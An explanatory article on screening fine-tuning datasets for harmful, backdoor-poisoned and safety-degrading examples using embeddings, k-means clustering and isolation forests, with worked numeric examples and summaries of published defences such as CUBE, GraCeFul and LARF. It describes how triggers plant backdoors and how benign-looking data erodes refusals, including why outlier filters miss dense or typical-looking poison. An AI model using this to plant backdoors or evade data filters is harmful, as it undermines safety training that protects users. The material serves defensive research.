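# Outlier-Based Filtering of Harmful Fine-Tuning Data with k-Means Clustering and Isolation Forests

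## Harmful fine-tuning data and the idea of removing what is unusual

Outlier-based filtering removes unusual examples from a language model's training data before training begins. A program turns each example into a list of numbers and deletes the examples whose numbers differ from those of the rest, in the hope of removing those that would make the model produce harmful outputs. Two standard algorithms for finding outliers are k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups, and isolation forests, which measure how few random cuts it takes to separate a point from all the others. Researchers have seldom tested either one directly on language-model fine-tuning data, so much of the evidence comes from related filters or other kinds of model.

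Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. The dataset usually consists of pairs of a prompt and the response the model should learn to give. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the response, the model computes a probability given the prompt and the preceding tokens, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise these probabilities. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, write the loss for one pair as the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its response tokens. Standard fine-tuning then averages the gradients, the directions in which the parameters should move, over all the pairs in a batch. This average does not distinguish good pairs from bad ones, so a response that complies with a dangerous request moves the parameters by the same rule as a worked maths problem.

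Most models available for fine-tuning have already gone through safety alignment, a stage of training that teaches them to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on even a small amount of the wrong data can undo this.

The people who run the fine-tuning often did not write the data. On a fine-tuning service, customers upload their own pairs and the provider trains the model. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer controls only the uploaded data, while the provider controls the training and may filter or change the upload. Some customers upload harmful pairs on purpose. More commonly, according to the survey, they picked up the pairs in the course of their work and did not or could not check them. The market for these services is changing. OpenAI closed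 its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026 and restricted access further in July, while Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service built for customers who bring their own data.

Developers who train on their own machines have a similar difficulty. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations tend to collect instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source contributors, and that these data are hard to vet. Public datasets can contain worse things than bad answers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses poisoned datasets that can trigger remote code execution, in which an outsider's commands run on the victim's computer. Synthetic data, which another language model writes, bring in that model's faults, and usually nobody reads through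 all the data.

### Three kinds of harmful example

A harmful example is any training pair that makes the fine-tuned model more likely to produce harmful outputs, even if the pair looks harmless. If someone added it to the data on purpose, it is also a poisoned example.

Some harmful examples are openly so, as when a prompt asks for a cruel message to send to a classmate and the response supplies one. The damage extends to requests that are not in the data. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, an older open model, only on harmful prompt-response pairs, its loss also fell on harmful pairs it had never trained on, which means it had become more likely to give harmful answers to new questions.

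Backdoor poison is training data that teaches a model to behave a certain way when a trigger appears. Suppose a few prompts in a customer-service dataset contain an odd phrase, and the response to each recommends the same brand of kettle. The fine-tuned model may then recommend that kettle whenever the phrase appears and behave normally otherwise. Li and colleagues also list long templates, themes and cues that cross from one language to another as triggers, and they prefer to think of a trigger as a pattern of conditions rather than a single string.

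Safety-degrading examples have harmless content but still weaken the model's refusals. One might be a request for names for a new bakery, answered with a long, obliging list. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *DataShield*. They used differences between average activations in Llama3-8B-Instruct to compute one direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and another that separates compliant responses from refusals. After they fine-tuned the model on benign data, harmful and harmless prompts remained easy to tell apart in its activations, but its activations on harmful prompts had moved clearly towards compliance. On this account, the model still distinguishes harmful prompts but complies anyway, and every obliging answer in the dataset contributes a little to the shift. Zhang and colleagues also observed that open-ended questions with longer answers weaken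 safety the most.

The damage from fine-tuning on harmless data depends heavily on the dataset. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning only on SST2, a set of short texts labelled by sentiment, barely changed the model's rate of harmful answers, while fine-tuning on harmful pairs raised it substantially.

The three kinds can overlap. Li and colleagues divide the resulting behaviour into triggered backdoors and safety alignment drift, which is a general change in what the model refuses and needs no trigger. They note that one attack can cause both. A filter has to look for something different in each kind of data. In openly harmful pairs it is forbidden content, in backdoor poison it is a repeated association, and in safety-degrading examples it may be only a manner of answering.

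### From the dataset to the tested model

As a running example, take a dataset of 10,000 pairs, of which 200 are harmful. In the notation of *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), the data come from a mixture

D = (1 − p) D_B + p D_H,

where D_B is the distribution of benign pairs, D_H the distribution of harmful ones, and p the harmful fraction. Here p is 0.02. This fraction is the contamination rate, and the person running the filter does not normally know it.

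The filter first converts each of the 10,000 pairs into an embedding, a vector that a neural network uses to represent text, often with hundreds or thousands of entries. Each embedding is a point in a latent space. The network has learned to place similar texts near one another, so the distance between two points tends to reflect how different their texts are. An outlier is a point that lies far from most of the others or is easy to separate from them.

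Next, an isolation forest scores each point by how unusual it is, or k-means assigns each point to a group. With k-means, the user must still decide whether small size, tightness or distance from the other groups makes a group suspicious. The user then removes every pair above a chosen score, or every pair in a suspicious group, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. None of these steps requires labels.

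Suppose the cut removes 500 pairs, 150 of them harmful. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful examples that the filter removes, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it removes, here 350 of 9,800, or 3.6%. Precision is the share of removed examples that are harmful, here 150 of 500, or 30%. The remaining 9,500 pairs include 50 harmful ones, so the contamination rate falls from 2% to about 0.5%.

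Precision is the hardest of these to keep high when harmful examples are rare. With recall R and false positive rate F,

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

A filter that caught all 200 harmful pairs but also removed 2% of the 9,800 harmless ones (196 pairs) would have a precision of only about 50%. Losing those harmless pairs may not matter much in a large dataset of routine questions. It matters more if they are the only pairs in a minority language or on a rare task, and those are the harmless pairs most likely to look unusual.

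These three figures describe the filter. Researchers usually measure its effect on the fine-tuned model by the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the unwanted behaviour. For a backdoor, the test prompts contain the trigger; otherwise they are ordinary harmful requests. Huang and colleagues report that some researchers count the answers that a moderation model flags, some have GPT-4 rate harmfulness on a five-point scale, and others match strings in the text. Figures from different papers can therefore rarely be compared directly.

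The tester also has to check that the model learned its task, because a filter that deleted all the data would also be safe. But task accuracy cannot replace a safety test. In the survey's experiments with Llama2-7B and SST2, accuracy hardly changed as the share of harmful data rose, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have noticed no problem. The most informative test compares the filtered model with one trained on all 10,000 pairs and another trained after removing 500 pairs at random. Random removal would take out about 10 of the harmful pairs, and any benefit it brings comes from the smaller dataset rather than from the detector.

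### The alternative of a moderation classifier

The more familiar way to screen training data is a moderation classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Its developers must first decide what counts as harm and then train it on examples of both kinds. Huang and colleagues report that large providers, including OpenAI and Google, adopted such screening for uploaded data after the first published attacks. They also found that one moderation model missed 7.71% of harmful data and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless data. At those rates, the model would miss 15 of the 200 harmful pairs in the running example and remove about 360 harmless ones, for a precision of roughly 34%. This would be hard for an outlier filter to match because it uses no definition of harm, and there seems to be little reason to choose an outlier filter alone for openly harmful content.

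The argument for outlier filtering is that classifiers miss some harmful examples. Summarising earlier studies, Zhang and colleagues write that Llama Guard, MD-Judge and OpenAI's moderation tool all fail to detect safety-degrading examples. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that guardrail models, which are classifiers of the same sort, detect far less when harmful material sits inside otherwise benign examples. An outlier filter needs no definition of harm, so in principle it can remove a kind of harmful example that nobody has described yet. But because it treats rarity as a sign of harm, it can also remove harmless examples. In a set of English cooking questions, a question in Finnish is an outlier, and so is a harmless one about income tax. Outlier filters can also miss harmful examples that resemble ordinary data. *The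 Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, in tests of three other text anomaly detectors, most configurations found no poisoned examples for this reason.

### Where filtering sits among the defences

In their 2024 survey, Huang and colleagues had already suggested looking for harmful fine-tuning data among the outliers. They observed that work on defences had concentrated on the training method, and proposed applying the best available outlier detection to the embeddings of the uploaded data instead. They considered SAFT, a filter by Choi, Du and Li, a good first attempt. SAFT factorises the embeddings and compares examples with a singular vector, which is roughly a main direction in which the embeddings vary. It is related to k-means clustering and isolation forests, but its results don't show how well those two detectors work.

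By 2026 filtering was an established category in classifications of defences. *Surgery* (2026) groups defences by the stage at which they act and places the removal of harmful data in the fine-tuning stage, along with methods that keep the model close to its aligned version. Nguyen and colleagues name four approaches within that stage: constraining the updates, adding safety data, changing the system prompt, and filtering. The filters they list include one that trains a model to rank examples and one that traces the influence of individual examples on the result, but not k-means or an isolation forest.

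Zhang and colleagues classify methods for finding safety-degrading examples by whether they use the loss, the gradients or the model's internal representations. Clustering embeddings is closest to the representation-based methods, but those, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, compare each example with reference examples whose status the defender already knows. k-means and isolation forests use only the dataset itself, so they are easy to set up, but their results depend on how the data is distributed.

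Filtering also requires someone who can read the data and delete from it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* instead assumes that the provider never sees the user data and has to make the model resilient before any arrive.

### Scattered points or a tight group

The premise of outlier filtering is that harmful examples differ from the rest in the embedding space. They can differ in two ways, and a filter that works for one may fail for the other.

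The 200 harmful pairs may be scattered, far from the harmless pairs and from one another. An isolation forest suits this case, since a few random cuts are enough to isolate each one. A search for suspicious clusters does not, because k-means assigns every point to the nearest cluster centre. Each harmful pair would generally be grouped with harmless ones, leaving no small harmful cluster for the user to remove.

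The 200 harmful points may instead sit close together, away from everything else. Given enough clusters, k-means may put them in one group that the user can inspect and delete. The isolation forest has trouble detecting them because each has 199 near neighbours. In a tree built on all 10,000 points, one cut may split the whole group from the rest, but separating its members from each other takes at least seven or eight further cuts on average, and the method treats points that need many cuts as normal. Deleting isolated points would therefore leave this group in the data. The scattered pairs would likewise remain if the user deleted only small dense groups.

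Whether harmful examples cluster or scatter depends partly on the kind of harm. Backdoor examples seem most likely to cluster, because they share a trigger, a response or both. Openly harmful requests on many subjects should scatter more, though a hundred variations on one request would not. Safety-degrading examples may do neither. The survey cites an encouraging result from Guan and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on the outliers among benign examples damages safety more than fine-tuning on benign examples picked by an earlier method. But they identified outliers by self-influence, which is computed from the model's gradients, and a gradient outlier may not be an outlier among text embeddings.

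The harmless data matter just as much. Many of the experiments in the survey mix harmful questions into a narrow task such as sentiment labelling or school mathematics, where almost any harmful question stands out by its subject alone. In a general collection of instructions, the same question is close to many other examples, so results on the narrow mixtures probably overstate how well a filter works. Outlier filtering also assumes that harmful examples are a minority. If a customer uploads only harmful pairs, there is no harmless majority for them to differ from, and the outliers will be the least typical harmful pairs.

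Whether harmful examples are scattered or clustered also depends on how the texts are embedded. An embedding that mainly encodes subject matter could spread 200 backdoor pairs across 200 topics, while one that is sensitive to their shared response could place the same pairs close together.

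## Choosing the embedding space

k-means and isolation forests work only with the numbers they receive. If harmful and harmless examples occupy the same region of the embedding space, neither algorithm can separate them, whatever its settings.

The usual first choice is a general text encoder, a network trained to embed text on any subject. Texts differ mostly in subject, length and format, so these differences account for most of the distance between the encoder's vectors, and harmfulness accounts for much less.

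Suppose someone is filtering data for a coding assistant with an encoder that gives only three numbers per pair. The first is the distance of the subject from programming, the second is how far the format departs from a short explanation followed by code, and the third is how strongly the text suggests wrongdoing. The average pair sits at (0, 0, 0). A recipe for lentil soup, which got into the data by accident, sits at (8, 3, 0). A program for secretly recording a colleague's typing sits at (0.5, 1, 1). Their distances from the average are

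recipe: √(8² + 3² + 0²) ≈ 8.5

recording program: √(0.5² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5

A harmless but long-winded answer about sorting, at (1, 2, 0), has a distance of 2.2. A filter that deletes the farthest pairs would remove the recipe first, and the sorting answer before the recording program. Multiplying the third number by ten would increase the recording program's distance to about 10, farther than the recipe's. But real embeddings have no coordinate labelled "harm" to multiply. Any information they encode about harm is usually spread thinly over many coordinates and mixed with other information.

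### Four kinds of embedding

A general-purpose sentence encoder requires the least computation of the neural options. It turns each text into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and one graphics card can process 10,000 pairs in minutes. It suits data in which the harmful examples are off-topic, such as requests for threatening letters in a set of mathematics problems. Many small encoders cut off text after the first few hundred tokens, so harm near the end of a long answer may not affect the vector.

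Another option is to take the vectors from the model that is about to be fine-tuned, as SAFT and DataShield do. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector for every token, called a hidden state. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so a pair of 300 tokens produces 9,600 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The user has to pick one or average several. Extracting the hidden states takes a single pass of each pair through the model.

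Hidden states contain information about harm. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with up to 99% accuracy using probes, small classifiers that take hidden states as input. A probe learns from labelled examples which direction matters, but k-means and isolation forests use no labels, so they can't favour the harmful direction over the others in which the texts vary. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that the direction of harmfulness can change from one category of risk to another, while the direction of refusal is more consistent. Harmful examples on different subjects may therefore not form a single group, even in a good embedding space.

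The choice of token matters too. In most language models, each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole pair. Averaging over all tokens is less sensitive to how the text ends, but it gives little weight to a few harmful sentences in a long answer. There is some evidence against relying on the last token. *Align in Depth* (2025) found that harmful and benign content become harder to tell apart in the hidden states as a harmful response continues. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* locates signals of refusal in a sparse pattern across layers and token positions, which a final or averaged vector can miss. Both studied attempts to get harmful answers out of finished models, so their findings apply only indirectly to training data.

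Gradients measure something different, namely what an example would do to the model. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, give the reasoning. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on example z, and let the model take one training step on z with learning rate η. The loss on another example z′ then falls by approximately

η ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩,

the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. If z′ is a harmful pair and the product is large, training on z makes the model more likely to produce the harmful answer, even if z is a harmless list of picnic ideas.

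He et al. compared hidden states and gradients on the same data. They ranked harmless examples by similarity to ten known harmful ones, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100, and measured how often it gave fully harmful answers. On Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the top 100 by hidden state raised the rate to 71.0% and the top 100 by gradient to 66.5%, compared with 13.0% for a random 100. On Dolly, a similar dataset, gradients did better, with 53.3% against 31.8% for hidden states. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the hidden-state ranking was reversed, with the 100 examples ranked most dangerous leading to a rate of 18.3% and the 100 ranked safest to 47.3%. This test used reference examples rather than outlier detection, but it is relevant to any filter that uses hidden states, because examples with similar hidden states do not always change the model in the same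 way.

Gradients have drawbacks too. Without normalisation, the method of He and colleagues favoured short texts. They got more informative results by using only the first ten tokens of each response, but this excludes any harm that starts later. Gradients also need far more storage than hidden states. For the output layer of Llama-2-7B alone, each gradient has 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, entries. At two bytes per entry, 10,000 gradients would take up 2.6 terabytes, whereas 10,000 last-token hidden states take up about 82 megabytes. *GradSentry* (2026), which filters backdoor examples by their gradients, lists memory among its limitations. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* calls gradient methods impractical at large scale and instead trains an encoder whose vectors predict an example's influence.

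It is unclear whether gradients are worth the extra compute. In one setting of the benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025), removing the 30 examples that a gradient method ranked as most unsafe improved safety more than removing a moderation classifier's top 30. However, Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* reports that filtering with a probe cut a harmful behaviour by 63%, more than gradient-based filtering did, with a tenth of the compute once the probe was trained. Neither study compared outlier detectors.

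The oldest option, a word-count vector, needs no neural network. It has one coordinate for each word in the dataset, and a common weighting multiplies each count by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. In the running example of 10,000 pairs, a strange word that appears in all 200 harmful pairs and no others has a weight of log(50), or about 3.9, while a word in half the pairs has a weight of 0.7 and a word in every pair has a weight of 0. This weighting makes a fixed trigger phrase stand out with very little computation, and RFTC, a filter for backdoor data, clusters vectors of this kind. However, a harmless rare word, such as "lentil" in a coding dataset, would stand out just as much, and a trigger that consists of a theme or tone may not contain any distinctive word.

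### Prompt, response or pair

If a developer embeds only the prompts, the filter cannot distinguish a dangerous request paired with a refusal from the same request paired with a helpful answer, although the two have opposite effects in training. If the developer had added 200 refusals to keep the model safe, the filter might delete them all as outliers.

Embedding only the responses avoids this and works well when the poisoned responses have something in common. It fails when a response is harmful only because of the question. For example, "Yes, that's fine, double the dose" could be about plant food or a child's medicine.

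A backdoor lies in the association between prompt and response, such as the odd phrase and the kettle recommendation, so the vector has to represent both for a detector to find it. The hidden state at the last response token does so in principle. With a sentence encoder, the user can join the two texts before encoding them, though a long response may then obscure a short prompt, or encode them separately and concatenate the vectors. Encoding them separately preserves both parts but doubles the number of coordinates, half of which may be useless for any particular kind of harm.

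### Scaling and dimension reduction

k-means uses Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line kind, so a coordinate with large values counts for more than one with small values. Hidden states often have a few coordinates that are many times larger than the others, and these can dictate the clusters. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives them all equal influence, including the ones that contain only noise.

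Scaling individual coordinates doesn't affect a standard isolation forest, because the algorithm picks a coordinate at random and cuts it at a random point between its lowest and highest values, and that range scales with the coordinate. The forest could find the recording program in the three-number example, since a cut on the third coordinate is likely to separate it at once if the other pairs are all near zero there. Such a cut is rare when harm is spread thinly across 4,096 coordinates.

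Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For vectors u and v that have been scaled to length 1, it is tied to Euclidean distance by

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v),

so scaling every vector to length 1 before running k-means makes it group points by direction. This helps when length reflects something irrelevant, as it did with the short texts that dominated the raw gradients. It does harm if the length is itself the warning sign.

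Outliers also stand out less in embeddings with thousands of coordinates, because the distances between points become more alike as irrelevant coordinates accumulate. Users therefore often reduce the number of dimensions first, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The user keeps the first few dozen directions.

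PCA can discard the harmful direction because it ranks directions by total variance, and a rare group contributes little of it. Suppose the examples vary along some direction with variance σ², and that a share p of them is harmful and lies a distance δ away from the rest. The variance along this direction is

σ² + p(1 − p)δ².

With σ = 1, p = 0.02 and δ = 3, the harmful group is three standard deviations from the rest, so a simple threshold on that direction would catch many of its members. But the group raises the variance along that direction only from 1 to about 1.18. If 50 directions of subject and style have more variance than that, PCA with 50 components will discard this one, and no detector can recover it afterwards. At a contamination rate of 10%, the same group would add 0.81 to the variance. PCA is therefore riskier when harmful examples are rare, which is when the filter is most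 needed to find them.

Alternatively, random projection replaces the coordinates with a smaller number of random linear combinations. It roughly preserves the distances between points without favouring high-variance directions, but it doesn't emphasise the direction associated with harmfulness either.

### The timing problem

Many of the best results for clustering come from backdoor defences that read the activations of a model already trained on the poisoned data. That model has learned to connect the trigger with the response, so its activations on poisoned examples tend to be similar. Someone who filters before fine-tuning has only the original model, which has not learned this connection, so the trigger is just an odd phrase in an otherwise ordinary prompt.

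Clustering hidden states taken after the model has trained on the poisoned data can stop a backdoor attack, as Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) show in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on question-and-answer data of which 10% was poisoned, and without a defence the attack succeeded 95% to 99% of the time. CUBE, a defence that clusters these hidden states, reduced the success rate to zero. However, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 3 to 3.6 percentage points, and the model had to be trained again on the filtered data.

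The obvious remedy is a trial fine-tune. The user trains a copy of the model on the whole dataset, uses the copy's hidden states to filter the data, then discards the copy and fine-tunes the original model on what remains. A training step takes roughly three times the computation of a forward pass, so three rounds of training and one of extraction take the equivalent of about ten forward passes per pair, compared with one for the untrained model. The trial roughly doubles the total training computation. Using a smaller model would reduce this, as would training the copy on a random sample of 2,000 pairs, which would contain about 40 of the 200 harmful ones, and then using it to embed all 10,000.

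A short trial may end before the model has learned the backdoor. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) tracked image classifiers through their first ten rounds of training on poisoned data. When every image with the trigger had the same false label, the attack success rate soon approached 100%. When the false labels were more varied, it remained below the accuracy on ordinary images, and for one type of attack it stayed near zero. A short trial could therefore miss backdoors with varied false labels, though language models may not learn them at the same pace.

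Wu and colleagues avoid the trial by using gradients. Their filter, GraCeFul, computes the gradient of the output layer for each pair in the untuned model. It then applies a cosine transform, which re-expresses the gradient as a sum of slow and fast waves, and keeps the slowest 1/64. After reducing these to 32 numbers with PCA, it divides the examples into two clusters by cosine distance and discards the smaller one. Recall was close to 100% and the average attack success rate fell to 0%, with little loss of accuracy. GraCeFul uses hierarchical clustering, so it is related to k-means filtering but does not test it. The filter works before training because the gradient depends on the response the model is about to learn. The poisoned responses in these tests all contained the same added text, which probably made their gradients unusually alike.

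Timing matters less for safety-degrading examples because they contain no trigger for the model to learn, and the refusal behavior they damage is already present in the original model.

### Choosing a layer, and LARF

In Hou and colleagues' image classifiers, the layer that best separated poisoned from harmless examples depended on the attack. With the same trigger and network, an earlier defence that clusters activations from the last hidden layer caught 99.5% of poisoned images when they all had one false label, but only 0.04% when the false label depended on the true one. In the second case, the poisoned images formed a distinct group in the early and middle layers, but the separation faded in the deeper ones. For a subtler trigger, most layers showed little separation.

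FLARE addresses this by combining values from every layer, then dropping layers from the end until the harmless images form one cohesive group. It caught all the poisoned images where the earlier defence had failed, with no false positives, although recall was as low as 80.5% for one attack on the same dataset. The method can't be applied directly to language models because it puts the layers on a common scale using statistics that image networks store during training and most language models don't. It also needs a model already trained on the poisoned data.

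For safety-degrading data there is a method that finds a suitable layer in the untuned model. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, call it LARF. It looks for the layer with the most control over refusals. The test set consists of 110 harmless instructions with a dangerous-sounding verb, such as a request for ways to kill time, which an overcautious model sometimes refuses. LARF multiplies the weights of one layer by 1 + α and counts the refusals, multiplies them by 1 − α instead and counts again, and computes

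k = (refusals when strengthened − refusals when weakened) / α.

It does this for α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, keeps the larger k, and moves on to the next layer. The layer with the highest k is the safety-sensitive one. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, this was layer 13, with a k of 370, which means a difference of 37 refusals at α = 0.1 or 74 at α = 0.2. It was also layer 13 in Llama3.1, but layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 25 in Qwen2, so users have to repeat the search for each model. Searching layers 11 to 31 of Llama3 requires 84 altered versions of the model and 9,240 short answers.

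LARF then needs two reference sets. Both contain the same 100 harmful prompts, once with refusals and once with harmful answers. At the chosen layer it takes the hidden state of the token that ends each pair and averages these within each set, which gives the vectors r_safe and r_unsafe. An example with hidden state r gets the score

cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe),

and the user removes the examples with the highest scores.

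Li and colleagues first tested whether LARF's ranking of training examples predicts how much they damage a model's safety. Before fine-tuning, Llama3.1 answered 3.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, it answered 18.5% when the examples were chosen at random, 39% when they were the highest-scoring, and none when they were the lowest-scoring. In Llama3, selecting by layer 13 produced more damaging sets than selecting by any other layer they tried. With Llama3 and Dolly, GradSafe, a method that uses only the gradients of the prompts, found more damaging examples than LARF by two of the three benchmarks. On Alpaca with Llama3.1, however, GradSafe's picks were less damaging than random ones.

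A filter has the harder task of making a useful dataset safer. The researchers drew 10,000 pairs from each of three datasets, removed the 2,000 highest-scoring pairs, and compared the result with that of removing 2,000 at random. The table gives the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 harmful prompts, first for random removal and then for LARF.

| Model | Magicoder (code) | PubMedQA (medicine) | MetaMath (mathematics) |
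|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 28.00% / 22.00% | 29.25% / 28.75% | 18.75% / 18.00% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.50% / 10.25% | 11.00% / 10.25% | 14.50% / 14.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.50% / 31.50% | 25.75% / 20.50% | 26.25% / 25.50% |

Accuracy on the intended tasks stayed within about 1% of the random baseline. The safety gains are real on the code data, at four to six points, and for Qwen2.5 on the medical data. Elsewhere they are at most three prompts out of 400, which could easily be chance. Results for larger models were also uneven on the medical data, where the rate was six points lower for Qwen2.5-72B but less than one point lower for Llama3-70B. The comparison also lacks a model trained on all 10,000 pairs, so it does not show how much of the total damage the filter prevented. The gains are modest given that the filter deletes a fifth of the data, and Li and colleagues write that filtering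 alone cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

LARF takes little compute, however. Scoring Alpaca took half an hour on one graphics card, while computing the gradients for He and colleagues' method took three hours on four cards.

A user could pass the same layer-13 vectors to k-means or an isolation forest, but LARF's results do not carry over to those methods. LARF is effective partly because it uses safe and unsafe reference sets to pick out one direction and ignore the rest, and an outlier detector has neither set. When the researchers dropped the safe set and used only the unsafe one, LARF's ranking became less accurate.

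### When the damaging examples form a dense group

The examples that LARF ranks highest are mostly long lists. Of the top 1,000 in Alpaca for Llama3.1, 872 had point-by-point answers, against an average of 276 per 1,000 in the dataset, and they were about two and a half times as long as the average answer. The list format itself causes some of the harm. When He et al. rewrote the responses in 100 random examples as lists, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. An embedding space that separates texts by format can therefore help detect examples that cause this kind of harm, provided the user searches the right part of it.

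Damaging examples are unlikely to lie at the edge of the embedding space. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, ran k-means on Alpaca using hidden states from Llama-2-7B-Chat. This is one of the few uses of k-means on language-model fine-tuning data, although they used it to find damaging examples rather than to filter them out. Each of the 20 clusters corresponded to a question format. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples from a cluster of list questions did 15.7% more damage to the model's safety than fine-tuning on the 100 examples most similar to known harmful data, and the researchers found a similar pattern in Dolly. These examples had many close neighbours, so an isolation forest or a search for small, remote clusters would probably miss them.

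Hsiung and colleagues suspected that the important factor is similarity to the data from the model's original safety training. To test this, they trained their own aligned models from the base versions of Llama-2, using safety examples that were either the most or the least similar to the later fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned the models and measured how often they gave harmful answers. When the 13B model was fine-tuned on summaries of chat conversations, the rate was 80.33% with the 5,000 most similar safety examples and 70.00% with the 5,000 least similar. Most other comparisons went the same way, usually by smaller margins. In one exception, the 7B model fine-tuned on openly harmful pairs was slightly safer with the similar safety data, at 67.00% against 69.67%.

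If this account is right, an outlier filter lacks information about the model's safety training that no embedding of the fine-tuning data can supply. The same dataset could damage two models with different safety training by different amounts, but its points in the latent space would look the same in both cases. Companies seldom publish their safety data, so most users cannot check it.

### Removing the noise from neutral words

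Even an openly harmful text consists mostly of ordinary words. If 10 of the 200 tokens in a response carry the harmful content, an average over all the tokens gives them 5% of the weight. The rest goes to articles, pleasantries and true statements that could just as well appear in a harmless answer.

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) proposed a gradient-based filter called DABUF in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. Like related methods, it scores training examples by their similarity to a small set of known unsafe ones. According to the revised paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, all these methods are weakened by neutral tokens in the unsafe set, which outweigh the tokens that make it unsafe, so a training example can score highly just for sharing the set's ordinary phrasing. The revised method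 works with either gradients or hidden states, and reduces the contribution of neutral tokens in both the training examples and the unsafe set before comparing them. It outperformed the leading methods, most of which were moderation classifiers, at finding examples that weaken refusals and at finding gender bias.

The same noise affects k-means and isolation forests whenever the embedding is an average over tokens, and the remedy would again be to give the neutral tokens less weight. However, it is hard to decide which tokens are neutral without a set of unsafe examples to compare against. Ignoring very common words is easy, but it leaves the benign facts in place, and in a coding dataset the rarest words in the recording program may well be its variable names.

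## k-means clustering as a filter

After embedding, every training pair is a point, and k-means divides the points into k groups, or clusters. The user chooses k. Each cluster has a centroid, the average of its members' coordinates, and the algorithm tries to minimise

J = Σⱼ Σ_{x ∈ Cⱼ} ‖x − μⱼ‖²,

where Cⱼ is cluster j and μⱼ is its centroid. J adds up the squared distance from every point to the centroid of its own cluster, so it is low when the clusters are compact.

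There are far too many possible groupings to try them all. The standard algorithm starts from a guess and improves it:

1. Seeding: choose k points as the first centroids.
2. Assignment: put every point in the cluster with the nearest centroid.
3. Update: move each centroid to the average of the points now in its cluster.
4. Stopping: repeat the assignment and the update until no point changes cluster.

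Neither the assignment nor the update can increase J, so the process always ends. It may not end at the best grouping, so users usually run it from several sets of seeds and keep the result with the lowest J.

### An example with eight points

In a small example, the embedding has two coordinates and the dataset has eight pairs. A (0, 0), B (0, 2), C (2, 0) and D (2, 2) are ordinary coding questions. E (1, 6) is an openly harmful request unlike anything else in the data. F (8, 2), G (9, 2) and H (10, 2) are backdoor examples that share a response. The number of clusters, k, is 2, and the seeds are A and B.

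In the first round, C joins A because its squared distance is 4 to A and 8 to B. The other five points are closer to B. The centroids then move, and each later round reassigns the points.

| Round | First cluster | Centroid | Second cluster | Centroid | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | (1, 0) | B, D, E, F, G, H | (5, 2.67) | 115.3 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | (1, 1) | E, F, G, H | (7, 3) | 70 |
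| 3 | A, B, C, D, E | (1, 2) | F, G, H | (9, 2) | 30 |

E changes cluster in the third round because its squared distance is 25 from (1, 1) and 45 from (7, 3). No point changes cluster in the fourth round, so the algorithm stops.

Random seeds can lie close together, as A and B do, so many programs use k-means++, a seeding rule that Arthur and Vassilvitskii published in 2007. It picks each new seed with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest existing seed. After A, it would pick F, G or H 83% of the time and E 12% of the time, since a lone outlier is also far from the existing seeds.

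### Turning clusters into removals

k-means gives groups, not verdicts. It would have returned two clusters even if all eight points had been harmless, so the user needs a separate rule for what to delete.

One rule scores each pair by its distance to the nearest centroid and deletes the pairs with the highest scores. *ELKI* (2019), an open-source library for data analysis, includes this rule but reports no known clear reference for it, only that it seems to be common practice in some areas. In the example, E has a score of 4, A and C have 2.2, and B, D, F and H have 1. The rule would correctly remove E first, but it would then remove A and C, which are ordinary questions, before any of the backdoor examples. G, at the exact centre of the poison, has a score of 0 and would be removed last.

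Deleting the smallest cluster instead removes F, G and H and keeps E. But with k = 3, J is lowest when E has its own cluster. E is then the smallest cluster, so the filter deletes it and keeps the backdoor examples.

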